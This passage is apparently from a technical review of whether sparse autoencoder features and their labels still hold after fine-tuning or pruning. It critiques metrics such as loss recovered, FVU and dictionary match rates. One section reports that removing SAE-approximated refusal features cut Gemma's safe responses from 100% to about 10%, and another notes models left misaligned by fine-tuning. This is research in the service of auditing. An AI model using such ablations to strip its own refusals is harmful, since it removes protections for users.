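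As a null baseline, one could add random noise to the original activations until the raw cosine fell to 0.960, then compute the feature-vector cosine. A result near 0.56 would mean that the drop reflects the SAE's sensitivity to any shift of that size. A much higher result would mean that fine-tuning moves activations in directions that especially affect the features. Until someone runs this test, the gap between the two cosines shows that the raw cosine is a poor guide to feature preservation, but not how much meaning has changed.

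### Which features flipped

Chopra also tried to identify the features that fine-tuning disrupts:

1. Subtract the original activations from the fine-tuned ones, then subtract the average difference.
2. Use a singular value decomposition to find the directions along which these differences vary most.
3. Take 500 activation vectors from the original model and push each one along one of these directions by one standard deviation.
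4. Count the features that flip, meaning that they switch on or off.
5. Flag the directions that cause unusually many flips, and look up labels for the ten features that flip most often in each.

A language model then sorted these features into seven groups, including code, safety and "collateral" (features with no clear connection to an assistant's abilities).

At layer 22, code features made up 40% of the flipped features after MultiNLI training and 25% after GSM8K training, although neither task involves programming. After WildJailbreak training, 30 features flipped at layer 7 and 10 at layer 22. For every other task, at least as many features flipped at layer 22 as at layer 7. Chopra concludes that fine-tuning disrupts features unrelated to the task and that safety training acts on earlier layers than other training does.

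These counts are weak evidence because the procedure always keeps ten features per flagged direction. For WildJailbreak, Chopra flagged three directions at layer 7 and one at layer 22, which gives the counts of 30 and 10. The 40% for MultiNLI is four features out of ten. The 50 flipped features for tool calling at layer 22 may come from a fallback rule that selects five directions when none stands out. The groups also depend on dictionary size. For tool calling at layer 22, the collateral share fell from 42.5% with 16,384 features to 12% with 262,144.

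The flips come from pushing the original model's activations in one direction at a time. A feature could flip in this test but not in the fine-tuned model, where many shifts happen together. Counting the features that fire on a given token in only one of the two models would have been more direct.

### Old features in new contexts

Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Feature Drift* that fine-tuning mostly changes when and how strongly existing features fire, and doesn't need to create new ones. If so, the original dictionary can still describe a fine-tuned model, but labels based on how features fired in the original model may be out of date.

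They compared six base models with their chat versions. The models came from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families and had 2 to 9 billion parameters. For three layers of each base model, they trained a TopK SAE with 65,536 features, of which 100 fire on each token. They then ran each pair of models on the same 10 million tokens of general web text and kept only tokens where the raw cosine between the two models was below 0.9. This left 13% to 17% of tokens, depending on the layer.

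On these tokens they computed two ratios. The explained ratio is the frozen SAE's squared error on the chat model's vector divided by the squared distance between the chat and base vectors. It ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, so the SAE's reconstruction was closer to the chat vector than the base vector was. The intersection ratio is the firing-set overlap at a single token, and it ranged from 0.1 to 0.5. If each model has 100 active features, the two models share about 18 of them at a ratio of 0.1 and about 67 at 0.5.

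An explained ratio below 1 is easy to achieve on tokens selected this way. If two vectors have the same length and a cosine of 0.9, the squared distance between them is 20% of their squared length, so an SAE whose squared error is below 20% of that squared length will have a ratio below 1 on every such token. A good reconstruction is also weak evidence that features have kept their meaning. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), SAEs with a partly untrained encoder or decoder gave about the same next-token prediction loss as fully trained ones.

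The low overlap is better evidence of drift, but it comes only from the tokens where the two models differed most. Galichin and colleagues give no overlap for the other 83% to 87% of tokens, where it is probably higher. They also can't rule out new features, since a frozen dictionary can only represent vectors using the old ones. The base SAEs reconstructed chat activations almost as well as SAEs trained on the chat models, which limits how much new features could contribute but doesn't exclude them.

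### Drifted features and refusal

In a further experiment, Galichin and colleagues connected drift to behaviour. Earlier work had traced chat models' refusal of harmful requests to a single refusal direction, the difference between a model's average activations on harmful and harmless prompts. In Gemma 2 2B, the researchers ranked features by how much more they activated on harmful prompts than on harmless ones, separately for the base and chat models. Only five features were in the top 64 for both models.

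They then combined the decoder directions in each list to approximate the chat model's refusal direction. Removing the chat-list approximation from the chat model's activations reduced safe responses to 100 harmful prompts from 100% to about 10%, while removing the base-list approximation reduced them only to about 70%. Adding the chat-list approximation made the model refuse about half of 100 harmless requests, while adding the base-list approximation made it refuse fewer than 5%.

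Some of the features that respond to harmful prompts in the chat model help control refusal, even though their decoder directions come from an SAE that was not trained on that model's activations. An auditor who used the base model's list to find refusal features would have missed most of them.

Part of the difference between the lists may come from the prompt format. The chat model received each request in its chat template, which marks the user's turn and the start of the reply, while the base model received plain text. Running both models on both formats would separate the effect of the format from the effect of the changed weights.

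### What drift does to recall and correlation

If drift only makes a feature stronger or weaker by a constant factor, activation correlation and top-activation recall both stay at 1, even though the model's behaviour can change. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) describes a method that discourages fine-tuning from adding or removing features in CLIP, a model that matches images with text. The fine-tuned model kept more of its original features than one trained with an ordinary penalty on large changes, but gave them different weights. In one example, fine-tuning corrected the model's answer by strengthening a "pirate ship" feature while keeping a weaker "schooner" feature. Because the training rewarded feature overlap, the high overlap isn't independent evidence of preservation, but it shows that a model can learn a task largely by changing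 how strongly old features fire.

When a feature starts to fire in a new context, the scores depend on how strongly it fires there. Suppose a feature for legal prohibitions fires on 100 tokens of a 10,000-token text, each time with an activation of 10. After fine-tuning, it fires on those tokens exactly as before, but also on 100 tokens in harmful requests.

| Activation on the 100 new tokens | Recall at $k=100$ | Correlation |
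|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 0.89 |
| 20 | 0 | 0.44 |

In the second row, someone labelling the feature from its strongest activations would now call it a feature for harmful requests. It still fires on every legal prohibition, so a detector that used it to flag legal prohibitions would catch them all, but half its alerts would be wrong. On text without harmful requests, both scores would be 1.

Separate scores for legal text and harmful requests would show that the feature has kept its old use and gained a new one, which a single score on mixed text hides. They would also make studies easier to compare, because the score on mixed text depends on how many harmful requests the text contains.

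### How concentrated the shifts are

If fine-tuning changed only a small group of features, an auditor could relabel those and keep the existing labels for the rest. In *SAE as a Crystal Ball*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on LIMO, a set of 817 mathematics problems with worked solutions, and applied the same SAE at layer 25 before and after training. Of the SAE's 28,672 features, the 100 that changed most accounted for 25% of the total change. Changes in the raw activations were spread more evenly across dimensions.

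The top 100 features make up only 0.35% of the dictionary, but on average each changed about 95 times as much as a feature outside the group. Still, 75% of the change lies outside the top 100, so relabelling only those 100 would not make the other features' original labels safe to use. Some concentration would appear even if fine-tuning were not selective, because a few features fire often and strongly while most are almost always inactive. Comparing each feature's shift with its usual activation would help to show how selective fine-tuning is, but the paper doesn't do this.

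The features that changed most seem to matter for mathematics, because the model's test scores fell quickly when they were zeroed. To see what these features represent, Zhang and colleagues predicted which features would shift by putting two worked solutions in the original model's prompt and measuring which features changed. The method correctly identified 57 of the 100 features that changed most in fine-tuning. A language model then sorted the predicted features into mathematics, code or dialogue, and put 93% of the top 100 under mathematics. Of 100 code features, only seven were among the 500 with the largest predicted shifts.

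This result leaves open whether the code features survived. The researchers predicted the shifts from mathematical text, where a code feature is usually inactive both before and after training. Such a feature could change a great deal on code without affecting the result. The finding also doesn't contradict Chopra's claim about disrupted code features, because neither study compared the two models on code.

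Zhang and colleagues, unlike Chopra, measured behaviour on the training task and outside it. Accuracy on a mathematics test rose from 74.7% to 81.3%, but the model got worse in most subjects of MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test. Its score fell by 9.8 points in engineering, 6.4 in chemistry and 0.2 in law, and rose by 1.5 in biology.

They then used the features to predict which subjects' accuracy would change most. For each subject, they measured how strongly the 100 predicted features responded to worked answers from that subject. Across three models, this score correlated with the size of the accuracy change at 0.77 to 0.81. For Qwen, comparing raw activations before and after fine-tuning gave a correlation of only 0.61, even though that method requires the fine-tuned model. The predictions were poor for a model trained with reinforcement learning, but improved a lot when the researchers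 used the features that had actually shifted.

This is some of the better evidence that shifts in SAE features are related to side effects on behaviour. However, the researchers picked the subjects with the largest and smallest changes, which tends to raise a correlation. The score also predicts only the size of a change, not whether a subject improved or got worse.

### Traces on unrelated text

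Testing on unrelated text is a more direct way to look for side effects. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) did this without an SAE in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, using 33 fine-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Most had learned false facts, for example about baking cakes, from synthetic documents. Others had learned to give bad advice, hide a secret word in a guessing game or, in one case, express a love of cats.

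The researchers ran each fine-tuned model and its original on 10,000 samples of ordinary web text and averaged the difference between their middle-layer activations at each of the first five tokens. They then used the average differences to steer the fine-tuned model and also translated them into words. For the cake model, steering produced text about baking, and the differences translated into words such as "culinary", even though the web text had nothing to do with cakes.

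To measure how informative these traces were, the researchers gave them to GPT-5 and asked it to work out what each model had been trained on. GPT-5 identified the general subject for 91% of the models when it had the traces and five test prompts, but for only 39% when it had 50 test prompts and no traces.

Fine-tuning didn't require any change to the models' activations on ordinary web text, but changing them was probably the easiest way to learn. If every training document is about cakes, a model can lower its loss by giving cake-related text a higher probability in every context. When the researchers replaced the part of the activations along this shift with the original model's values, the fine-tuned models became worse at predicting their training documents, but the Qwen and Llama models became better at predicting web text. In those models, the shift had therefore made predictions on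 unrelated text slightly worse.

Several controls weakened the traces:

- Adding one sample of general text for every ten training documents reduced them substantially. With equal amounts of each, GPT-5 could no longer reliably identify the subject. The models also learned the false facts less well, especially the Llama model.
- Training on fewer documents had a similar effect, again at the cost of weaker learning.
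- Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left no clear traces.
- Models that other researchers had adapted to broad fields such as biomedical images had only faint traces, although GPT-5 could still sometimes identify the field.

Results from narrow fine-tuning may therefore overstate how much a typical chat model changes on unrelated text. But a behaviour can persist even when its trace weakens. When Minder and colleagues mixed ordinary conversations into the bad-advice training, the traces weakened but the models remained misaligned.

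The standard feature measures could easily miss a trace of this kind. Suppose a cake feature has a threshold of 1 and a score of 0 on most web text, and fine-tuning adds 1.5 to its score everywhere. The feature now fires on nearly every token, but a test that requires a minimum firing rate in the original model would exclude it. A feature that already fired on most tokens would pass the minimum, but the same constant shift would leave its correlation and recall close to 1. Chopra's flip analysis would also miss the shift, because it first subtracts the average difference.

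Comparing each feature's average activation in the two models would catch both cases if it includes features that were inactive in the original model. The first few tokens should be averaged separately, since the traces are generally weaker later in a text. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) uses a related check as a baseline. At each checkpoint, it averages the model's activations over 115 neutral prompts, passes the average through a frozen SAE with 256 features, and uses the changes to predict misalignment. Averaging before encoding preserves a constant shift but can hide a feature that fires strongly on only a few prompts.

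## Replacing activations with the dictionary's reconstruction

Splicing tests whether the SAE captures what a model needs to predict text, which comparing features between two models does not show. Researchers replace each activation vector $x$ at the read-out layer with the SAE's reconstruction $\hat{x}$, run the remaining layers, and compare the outputs with those of the same model without the SAE. Most claims that an SAE "transfers" to a modified model rest on this test or on how close $\hat{x}$ is to $x$.

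### The scores

Let $H$ be the model's cross-entropy loss without the SAE, $H_{\text{SAE}}$ its loss with the reconstruction spliced in, and $H_0$ its loss when zeros replace the activations. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a widely used set of tests for SAEs, define

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{H_0 - H_{\text{SAE}}}{H_0 - H}.$$

The score is 1 if splicing leaves the loss unchanged and 0 if it does as much harm as the zeros. The KL score applies the same idea to the output distributions. If $D_{\text{SAE}}$ is the average KL divergence between the model's normal outputs and its outputs with the SAE, and $D_0$ is the divergence with zeros, then

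$$\text{KL score} = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{SAE}}}{D_0}.$$

The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) needs no splicing, because it compares only the vectors at the read-out layer:

$$\text{FVU} = \frac{E\|x-\hat{x}\|^2}{E\|x-\bar{x}\|^2}, \qquad \text{explained variance} = 1 - \text{FVU},$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the average activation vector.

Suppose a model's loss is 2.0 normally, 2.5 when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the activations, and 12 when zeros replace them. Loss recovered is (12 − 2.5) / (12 − 2.0) = 0.95, even though the reconstruction raises perplexity from 7.4 to 12.2. The score is high because zeroing the residual stream damages the model so much that almost any sensible reconstruction does well by comparison. The plain increase in loss, here 0.5, is harder to misread.

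A different problem with explained variance is that papers compute it differently. *Llama Scope* (He, Shu et al., 2024), a set of SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B, divides the squared reconstruction error by the average of $\|x\|^2$ without subtracting the mean. Suppose the activations are (10, 1) on half the tokens and (10, −1) on the other half, and a useless SAE always returns (10, 0). Its explained variance is 0 with the mean subtracted, but 0.99 by the *Llama Scope* formula.

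Even an accurate high score is weak evidence about the features themselves. Karvonen and colleagues call good reconstruction from few features necessary but not sufficient, since an infinitely wide SAE could in theory reconstruct every vector with a single feature and explain nothing. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a less extreme case. Loss recovered was about 0.97 for SAEs trained on either 5 million or 500 million tokens, but the average absorption fraction rose from 11% with the smaller training set to 34% with the larger one.

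### A modified model compared with itself

Researchers usually compute these scores on the modified model alone, with and without the SAE. To see what this misses, suppose pruning raises the loss of the model in the example from 2.0 to 3.5.

| | Loss without SAE | Loss with SAE | Loss with zeros | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.0 | 2.5 | 12 | 0.95 |
| Modified model | 3.5 | 4.0 | 12 | 0.94 |

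Loss recovered hardly changes, although the modified model's own perplexity rises from 7.4 to 33. Each score uses only one row of the table, so a splicing score for the modified model doesn't measure behavioural preservation, which concerns the change between rows in the first column.

A score for the modified model means little without the original model's score. Even when the two scores agree, the SAE may simply work equally badly on both models. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) reports that a Gemma Scope SAE added 0.863 to the loss of the base Gemma 2 2B and 0.886 to that of its chat version, and concludes that the SAE transfers. The two increases are close, but each multiplies the model's perplexity by about 2.4.

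### From base models to chat models

The first splicing tests on fine-tuned models, in 2024, compared base models with their chat versions. SAEs trained on the middle layers of the base Mistral-7B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B worked almost as well in the chat models as SAEs trained on the chat models themselves. Base-model SAEs failed in the chat version of Gemma v1 2B, whose weights differ more than usual from those of its base model.

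These tests excluded activation vectors of unusual length, which made up less than 1% of tokens. Most came from the marker that opens a text. The SAEs reconstructed these vectors badly, and the errors spread because later tokens draw on that marker. Training the Mistral SAE on 5 million more tokens, this time with the chat model's activations, largely fixed the problem. (Karvonen and colleagues also leave special tokens out of every evaluation, because some SAEs never trained on them.)

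Kutsyk and colleagues (2024), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?*, extended the tests to narrower fine-tuning, using Mistral-7B fine-tuned on mathematics and Gemma v1 2B fine-tuned first for chat and then on Python code. They tested the models on the kind of text each SAE had been trained on, which was outside the models' new specialities. They also excluded unusually long vectors when measuring loss and variance.

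| Model | Loss without SAE | Loss with SAE | Increase | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, base | 1.78 | 1.93 | 0.15 | 0.68 |
| Mistral, mathematics | 1.94 | 2.10 | 0.16 | 0.58 |
| Gemma, base | 2.65 | 3.16 | 0.51 | 0.97 |
| Gemma, Python | 3.29 | 7.50 | 4.21 | −10.27 |

For Mistral, splicing in the SAE raises the loss by about the same amount before and after fine-tuning. But the "increase" column doesn't show that fine-tuning alone raised the loss on this text by 0.16, as much as splicing in the SAE does.

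The SAE fails to reconstruct Gemma's activations. Its explained variance is −10.27, which means its squared error is more than 11 times the variance of the activations. Returning the average activation vector every time would be far more accurate.

Some of Gemma's features still seemed to survive. Kutsyk and colleagues computed activation correlations for 1,000 features in each model pair. The mean was 0.958 for Mistral and 0.39 for Gemma, but about 10% of the Gemma features were above 0.8. The researchers warn that these high correlations could be noise. The correlations also don't necessarily contradict the failed reconstruction, because a feature whose activations all became five times larger would keep a correlation of 1 but add far too much to the reconstruction.

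Later Gemma models gave better results. Lieberum and colleagues had the chat version of Gemma 2 9B write 1,024 replies and spliced in SAEs trained on either the base or the chat model. The base SAEs raised the loss only slightly more than the chat SAEs did. Researchers now use this result to justify reusing base SAEs on chat models. For example, *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) cites the 2024 results as its reason for applying base Gemma Scope SAEs directly to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B in a study of safety and language features. The results are much stronger evidence for the reconstructions than for the old feature labels because, as Galichin and colleagues argue, the old features can remain useful for describing a chat model while firing in different contexts.

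### The last layers

A newer test covers more of the network. In *DLM-Scope*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied diffusion language models, which start from masked text and fill in the gaps over several steps instead of writing from left to right. They trained one set of SAEs on the base version of Dream-7B and another, with identical settings, on its instruction-tuned version. They then spliced each set into the instruction-tuned model at layers 1, 5, 10, 14, 23 and 27.

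At the first five of these layers, the two sets had nearly the same effect on loss. At layer 27, the deepest tested, the base SAE raised loss more, especially on the model's own answers to instructions. Wang and colleagues infer that the base SAE lacks directions that the tuned model uses to follow instructions. This fits Chopra's results on Gemma 3 1B, where fine-tuning also changed the feature vectors most at the deepest layer tested. The early tests used middle layers, so they may have measured transfer where it is easiest.

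*DLM-Scope* also found that inserting an SAE at shallow layers sometimes lowered the loss, which would put loss recovered above 1. Loss can therefore be a misleading way to judge a splice, because it can improve even though the SAE has changed the model's outputs. KL divergence would measure this change as a departure from normal behaviour.

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports another poor result from a last layer, with a base SAE explaining only 50% of the variance after the final block of the instruction-tuned Qwen3-1.7B. The paper gives no figure for the base model, so fine-tuning may not be the cause. An earlier check gave 82%, but it used activations from four blocks earlier, which the SAE was not designed for. A decent score therefore doesn't prove that the SAE was applied at the right layer. Intervening on the selected features still flipped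 the model's response in all 30 test cases, so a few features can remain useful when the dictionary as a whole reconstructs activations poorly.

### Pruned models and pruned dictionaries

Gupte and colleagues (2025) used Wanda to prune half the weights of GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B, then compared the original SAEs with new ones trained on the pruned models. As a shortcut, they also tried pruning the original SAEs' encoders and decoders. On GPT-2, deleting up to 90% of an SAE's weights raised reconstruction error only slightly at the residual stream and MLP outputs. Attention outputs were somewhat more sensitive.

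For Gemma, they ran the *SAEBench* tests at layer 12. These are the results for the residual stream:

| SAE | KL divergence from splicing | KL score | Loss recovered | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.114 | 0.989 | 0.988 | 0.867 |
| Original, 25% pruned | 0.112 | 0.989 | 0.990 | 0.867 |
| Original, 50% pruned | 0.189 | 0.981 | 0.982 | 0.828 |
| Retrained | 0.219 | 0.978 | 0.982 | 0.883 |

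In the table, the original SAE does as well as the lightly pruned one and better than the heavily pruned one. This supports the conclusion that neither pruning nor retraining is necessary, whereas Gupte and colleagues conclude that pruning an SAE can replace retraining it.

The retrained SAE explains the most variance but disturbs the outputs the most, with nearly twice the KL divergence of the original SAE. Squared error counts every direction equally, while later layers depend on some directions far more than others, so an SAE can do well on one measure and badly on the other. The retrained SAEs may also not have been very good, which would make them an easy baseline to match. On RAVEL, which tests whether editing features can change one fact about a city or person without changing others, the retrained SAE for MLP outputs scored between 0.19 and 0.54, against 0.47 to 0.83 for the original.

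The loss scores at the other two sites are not usable. Zeroing the output of a single attention block hardly changes the loss, so the denominator of loss recovered is tiny. The losses for the pruned and retrained SAEs are also multiples of 1/64, the smallest step that bfloat16 can represent between 2 and 4. One step is enough to move loss recovered from 1.000 to 0.667. For MLP outputs, the model's loss without any SAE is 5.056 in the original SAE's column and 3.125 in the others, although it should be the same in every column.

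The study also reports that the original and lightly pruned SAEs did best on spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation, two tests of how well features separate concepts. Chanin audited both tests in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* and concluded that nobody should use them to evaluate SAEs.

All of these scores come from the pruned model. Without the unpruned model's results on the same text, they can't show how much Wanda changed Gemma's behaviour or whether the SAE got worse.

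### A low reconstruction error in a broken model

Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó's *How Pruning Reshapes Features* applied the official Gemma Scope SAE at layer 12 of Gemma 3 1B before and after pruning. It measured reconstruction and perplexity, and the two results conflicted sharply.

| Gemma 3 1B | Perplexity | FVU | Features firing per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpruned | 64.2 | 0.011 | 11.4 |
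| Magnitude, 30% | 333 | 0.024 | 10.0 |
| Wanda, 30% | 822 | 0.016 | 10.4 |
| Magnitude, 50% | over 1,000,000 | 0.077 | 4.5 |
| Wanda, 50% | 34,020 | 0.024 | 11.0 |

Pruning half the weights with Wanda makes the model useless, but the SAE still appears to explain 97.6% of the variance in its activations. Borobia and colleagues advise people who prune with Wanda to keep using their existing SAEs, at least up to moderate sparsity.

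FVU doesn't track behaviour here. Two of the copies have the same FVU of 0.024, but their perplexities are 333 and 34,020. At 30%, the Wanda copy has the lower FVU but the higher perplexity. FVU is also misleading in the comparison with Gemma 2 2B, where Wanda at 50% raised FVU from 0.267 to 0.373 but only about doubled perplexity, from 410 to 904.

This pattern has several possible explanations, which could all be true. The simplest is that FVU, like any reconstruction error, doesn't depend on the original activations, so the dictionary can reconstruct vectors well even when they are wrong for their tokens.

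An SAE at layer 12 also can't detect damage to the 13 layers after it, which Wanda pruned along with the rest of the network. Feeding the pruned model's layer-12 activations into the unpruned model's later layers would show how much of the harm comes from each half of the network. The paper includes no such test and doesn't report a spliced loss for the official SAEs.

The third likely cause is that a few very large activations account for most of the variance, as Delisle and Tan found in other models. Suppose 98% of the variance lies along one direction that the SAE reproduces exactly, so all the error falls in the other 2%. An FVU of 0.011 would then mean an error equal to 55% of the variance in that remainder. An FVU of 0.024 would mean 120%, which is worse than ignoring the remainder. A change that looks negligible in the table could therefore mean that the SAE no longer reconstructs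 the part of the activations that carries most of the features.

Borobia and colleagues also trained their own SAEs, after rescaling every activation dimension to the same variance so that none could dominate. On the unpruned Gemma 3, these SAEs had a fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) of 0.367, more than 30 times the official SAE's, even though they used 64 features per token instead of about 11. Shorter training probably explains part of the gap. But on Gemma 2 2B the same recipe gave 0.409, compared with 0.267 for the official SAE, so something about Gemma 3 seems to make the official SAE look unusually good.

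The SAEs that they trained on pruned copies of Gemma 3 give a further reason for distrust. Their FVU fell as the model got worse, from 0.367 with no pruning to 0.278 with Wanda at 50% and 0.241 at 60%. Borobia and colleagues suggest that pruning makes the activations geometrically simpler. If so, a broken model may be easier to reconstruct precisely because it no longer represents as much. (Llama 3.2 1B did the opposite under magnitude pruning, with FVU rising from 0.356 to 0.487.)

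Loss recovered wouldn't have resolved the question, because its denominator, the increase in loss from zeroing the activations, could be small or negative. A perplexity of 34,020 is a loss of 10.4, and guessing uniformly among Gemma 3's roughly 262,000 tokens gives about 12.5. If zeroing the activations made the model guess uniformly, the denominator would be only about 2, and if zeroing lowered the loss, it would be negative. KL divergence from the unpruned model would be much easier to interpret.

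The perplexities should be treated with caution. Taylor and McCoy measured 10.8 for an unpruned Gemma 3 1B, so a baseline of 64.2 is poor. Borobia and colleagues partly attribute Gemma 2's even worse 410 to their use of 256-token blocks. Wanda also did more harm to Gemma 3 than magnitude pruning at 20%, 30% and 40%, which is strange because it normally does less, and the paper's text says that it always did less. A fault in the pruning or the evaluation might have exaggerated the damage. Even then, FVU would be a poor measure of that damage, because it stayed low on whatever model the pruning produced. The match rate with a newly trained dictionary also suggests that the features were not well preserved, since it was only 30.6% for the Wanda copy at 50%.

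### What the reconstruction leaves out

The error $e = x - \hat{x}$, which every score so far treats as a quantity to keep small, can also contain information. In *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Riggs and Tegmark (2025) studied the part of the error that no linear function of the activations can predict. They found that this part causes a proportional share of the rise in loss when an SAE is spliced in, so the model evidently uses some of the information the dictionary misses.

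*The Dark Subspace of Fine-Tuning Memorisation* (2026) applies the same idea to membership inference on fine-tuned models, which means using a model's activations to tell whether a particular document was in its fine-tuning data. The researchers split each activation vector into the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ and the error $e$, and trained separate detectors on each. In controlled tests on Pythia models, detectors performed worse on the reconstruction than on the full activations, but detectors trained on the error recovered much of the lost signal. Across ten model and SAE combinations from six architecture families, detectors performed better on the error than on the reconstruction.

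The obvious alternative explanations don't account for this. The researchers checked whether the detectors relied on vector length, document length or the words in the documents, and also retrained the detectors with shuffled labels.

Methods that try to remove private data by editing features often add the error $e$ back after the edit, as Karvonen and colleagues do in some of their tests, to avoid disturbing the model more than necessary. If $e$ carries evidence of a document, adding it back restores that evidence, however the features were edited. The study shows only that a detector can find this evidence, not that the model can reproduce the document or that its answers depend on the evidence.

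If fine-tuning mostly changed the error vectors $e$, before-and-after checks of activation correlations and FVU might not reveal it. Comparing the two models' error vectors token by token would measure the change directly, and anyone who has already run a frozen SAE on both models has the data to do this.

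## Training a second dictionary and matching the features

A frozen SAE has no direction for a concept that the original model lacked, so anything new in a modified model ends up in the reconstruction error or spread over old features. A second SAE trained on the modified model can learn directions for these new concepts. It can also reveal features that have moved. For example, if the concept of legal prohibitions now lies along a different direction, the frozen feature may fire more weakly, while the new SAE may contain a feature that fires on the same tokens as the old one did but has a different decoder direction.

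The two dictionaries list their features in unrelated orders, so researchers first have to work out which new feature, if any, corresponds to each old one.

### Three match rates

*How Pruning Reshapes Features* compares decoder directions, usually with a cut-off of 0.7 for the cosine, and defines three match rates:

- The one-way rate is the share of original features whose most similar new feature reaches the cut-off.
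- The mutual-nearest-neighbour rate also requires the original feature to be the one most similar to that new feature.
- The greedy one-to-one rate comes from pairing the two most similar features, setting both aside, and repeating until no remaining pair reaches the cut-off.

Suppose each dictionary has three features with these cosines:

| | New 1 | New 2 | New 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old 1 | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
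| Old 2 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.20 |
| Old 3 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

All three old features are closest to New 1, so the one-way rate is 100%. New 1 is closest to Old 1, so only that pair is mutual, and the mutual rate is 33%. Greedy pairing matches Old 1 with New 1 and then Old 2 with New 2, for a rate of 67%.

Papers name and compute match rates differently. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) calls its one-way rate the "fraction paired" and ignores the sign of the cosine, so two opposite directions count as a match.

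Decoder cosine only makes sense if both models use the same coordinates, which a pruned copy normally shares with its original but models of different widths do not. For models of different widths, Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, paired features by activation correlation. They then tested whether the paired features had similar spatial relations in the two models, using random pairings as a baseline. They dropped pairs whose strongest tokens were mostly punctuation or had no keyword in common, which raised the scores, so their results describe the features that pair well rather than whole dictionaries.

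### Two dictionaries for one unchanged model

Match rates are hard to interpret because SAE training is unstable. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs on the same layer of Pythia-160M, with the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, changing only the random seed that set the starting weights. They counted a feature as shared if it matched the same feature in the other SAE by both encoder and decoder direction, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 for each. Only 42% of features met this standard, and 30% did for a larger dictionary on Llama 3 8B.

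Unmatched features can still be interpretable. One feature with no counterpart in the other seed's dictionary fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label predicted its activations well.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 and found that a feature reappeared in another SAE about 75% of the time on average. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained three per setting on Pythia-70M and counted features that reappeared in both other SAEs. The results depend heavily on the training recipe and the criterion:

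| Study | Setting | Match between seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2, 64 active features | about 75% |
| Lim and colleagues | Pythia-70M, 64 active features | 64% |
| Lim and colleagues | Pythia-70M, 256 active features | 3% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M | 42% |
| Yeung | GPT-2 small, activation correlation above 0.9 | 23% |
| *How Pruning Reshapes Features* | Three models, mutual nearest neighbours | 1.1–3.9% |

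Features are unlikely to match by chance. When Lim and colleagues rotated one dictionary at random, no feature had a match above 0.7. Matched features from different seeds also fired on the same tokens, with a median activation correlation of 0.90, while each feature's second-best match had a correlation near zero. A match between SAEs trained from different seeds is therefore good evidence that they found the same feature, but a failure to match is weak evidence that the model has changed.

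Features that fail to reappear tend to matter less. In the GPT-2 study, unstable features fired on 0.18% of tokens and stable ones on 0.44%. Substrings came up more than three times as often in the labels of unstable features as in those of stable ones. Removing stable features worsened reconstruction and next-token loss much more than removing unstable ones, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four unstable features for every stable one.

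### Match rates after pruning

Borobia and colleagues trained three to five SAEs for each pruned and unpruned model in *How Pruning Reshapes Features*. These are some of their mutual-nearest-neighbour rates between the original and pruned dictionaries:

| Model and share of weights removed | Magnitude | Wanda |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B, 20% | 73.2% | 83.9% |
| Gemma 3 1B, 30% | 52.1% | 66.9% |
| Gemma 3 1B, 60% | 1.2% | 17.3% |
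| Gemma 2 2B, 30% | 21.3% | 79.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, 50% | 51.1% | 71.1% |

Wanda preserves more matches than magnitude pruning in every row, and matches fall as pruning gets heavier. But match rates don't closely follow changes in the model's behaviour. On Gemma 3 at 20% pruning, the Wanda copy has more matches than the magnitude-pruned copy but three times its perplexity (286 against 93.8). On Llama, half the features still match even though magnitude pruning has raised perplexity from 17.7 to 2,583.

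A dictionary for a pruned model matches the original at 50% to 80%, but two dictionaries for the same unpruned model match at under 4%. The likely explanation is a shared seed, since pruning a model should not make two differently seeded SAEs agree more. The paper also uses "seed 0 as the reference for cross-condition comparisons", which most naturally means that the original and pruned SAEs both started from seed 0.

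Google DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in Gemma Scope started from the same seed, which probably inflated an earlier study's matches between features in neighbouring layers.

The 50% to 80% match rates that Borobia and colleagues report are 18 to 29 times the rate between seeds. This ratio mostly measures how much the starting weights matter, because it compares SAEs with a shared start to SAEs with different starts. It is therefore weak evidence for their conclusion that they are measuring real effects of pruning. They lack a control SAE trained from seed 0 on the unpruned model, with some trivial change to the data. With Wanda at 20%, the match rate was 84%. Pruning would account for the whole 16-point shortfall if the control matched the original at 100%, and for none of it if the control also matched at 84%.

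### Do rare features survive better?

Borobia and colleagues sorted the original features into fifths by how often they fired, then measured how many in each fifth had a match after pruning.

| Model and pruning | Rarest fifth | Most frequent fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B, magnitude 30% | 76.0% | 14.6% |
| Gemma 3 1B, Wanda 50% | 65.2% | 0.6% |
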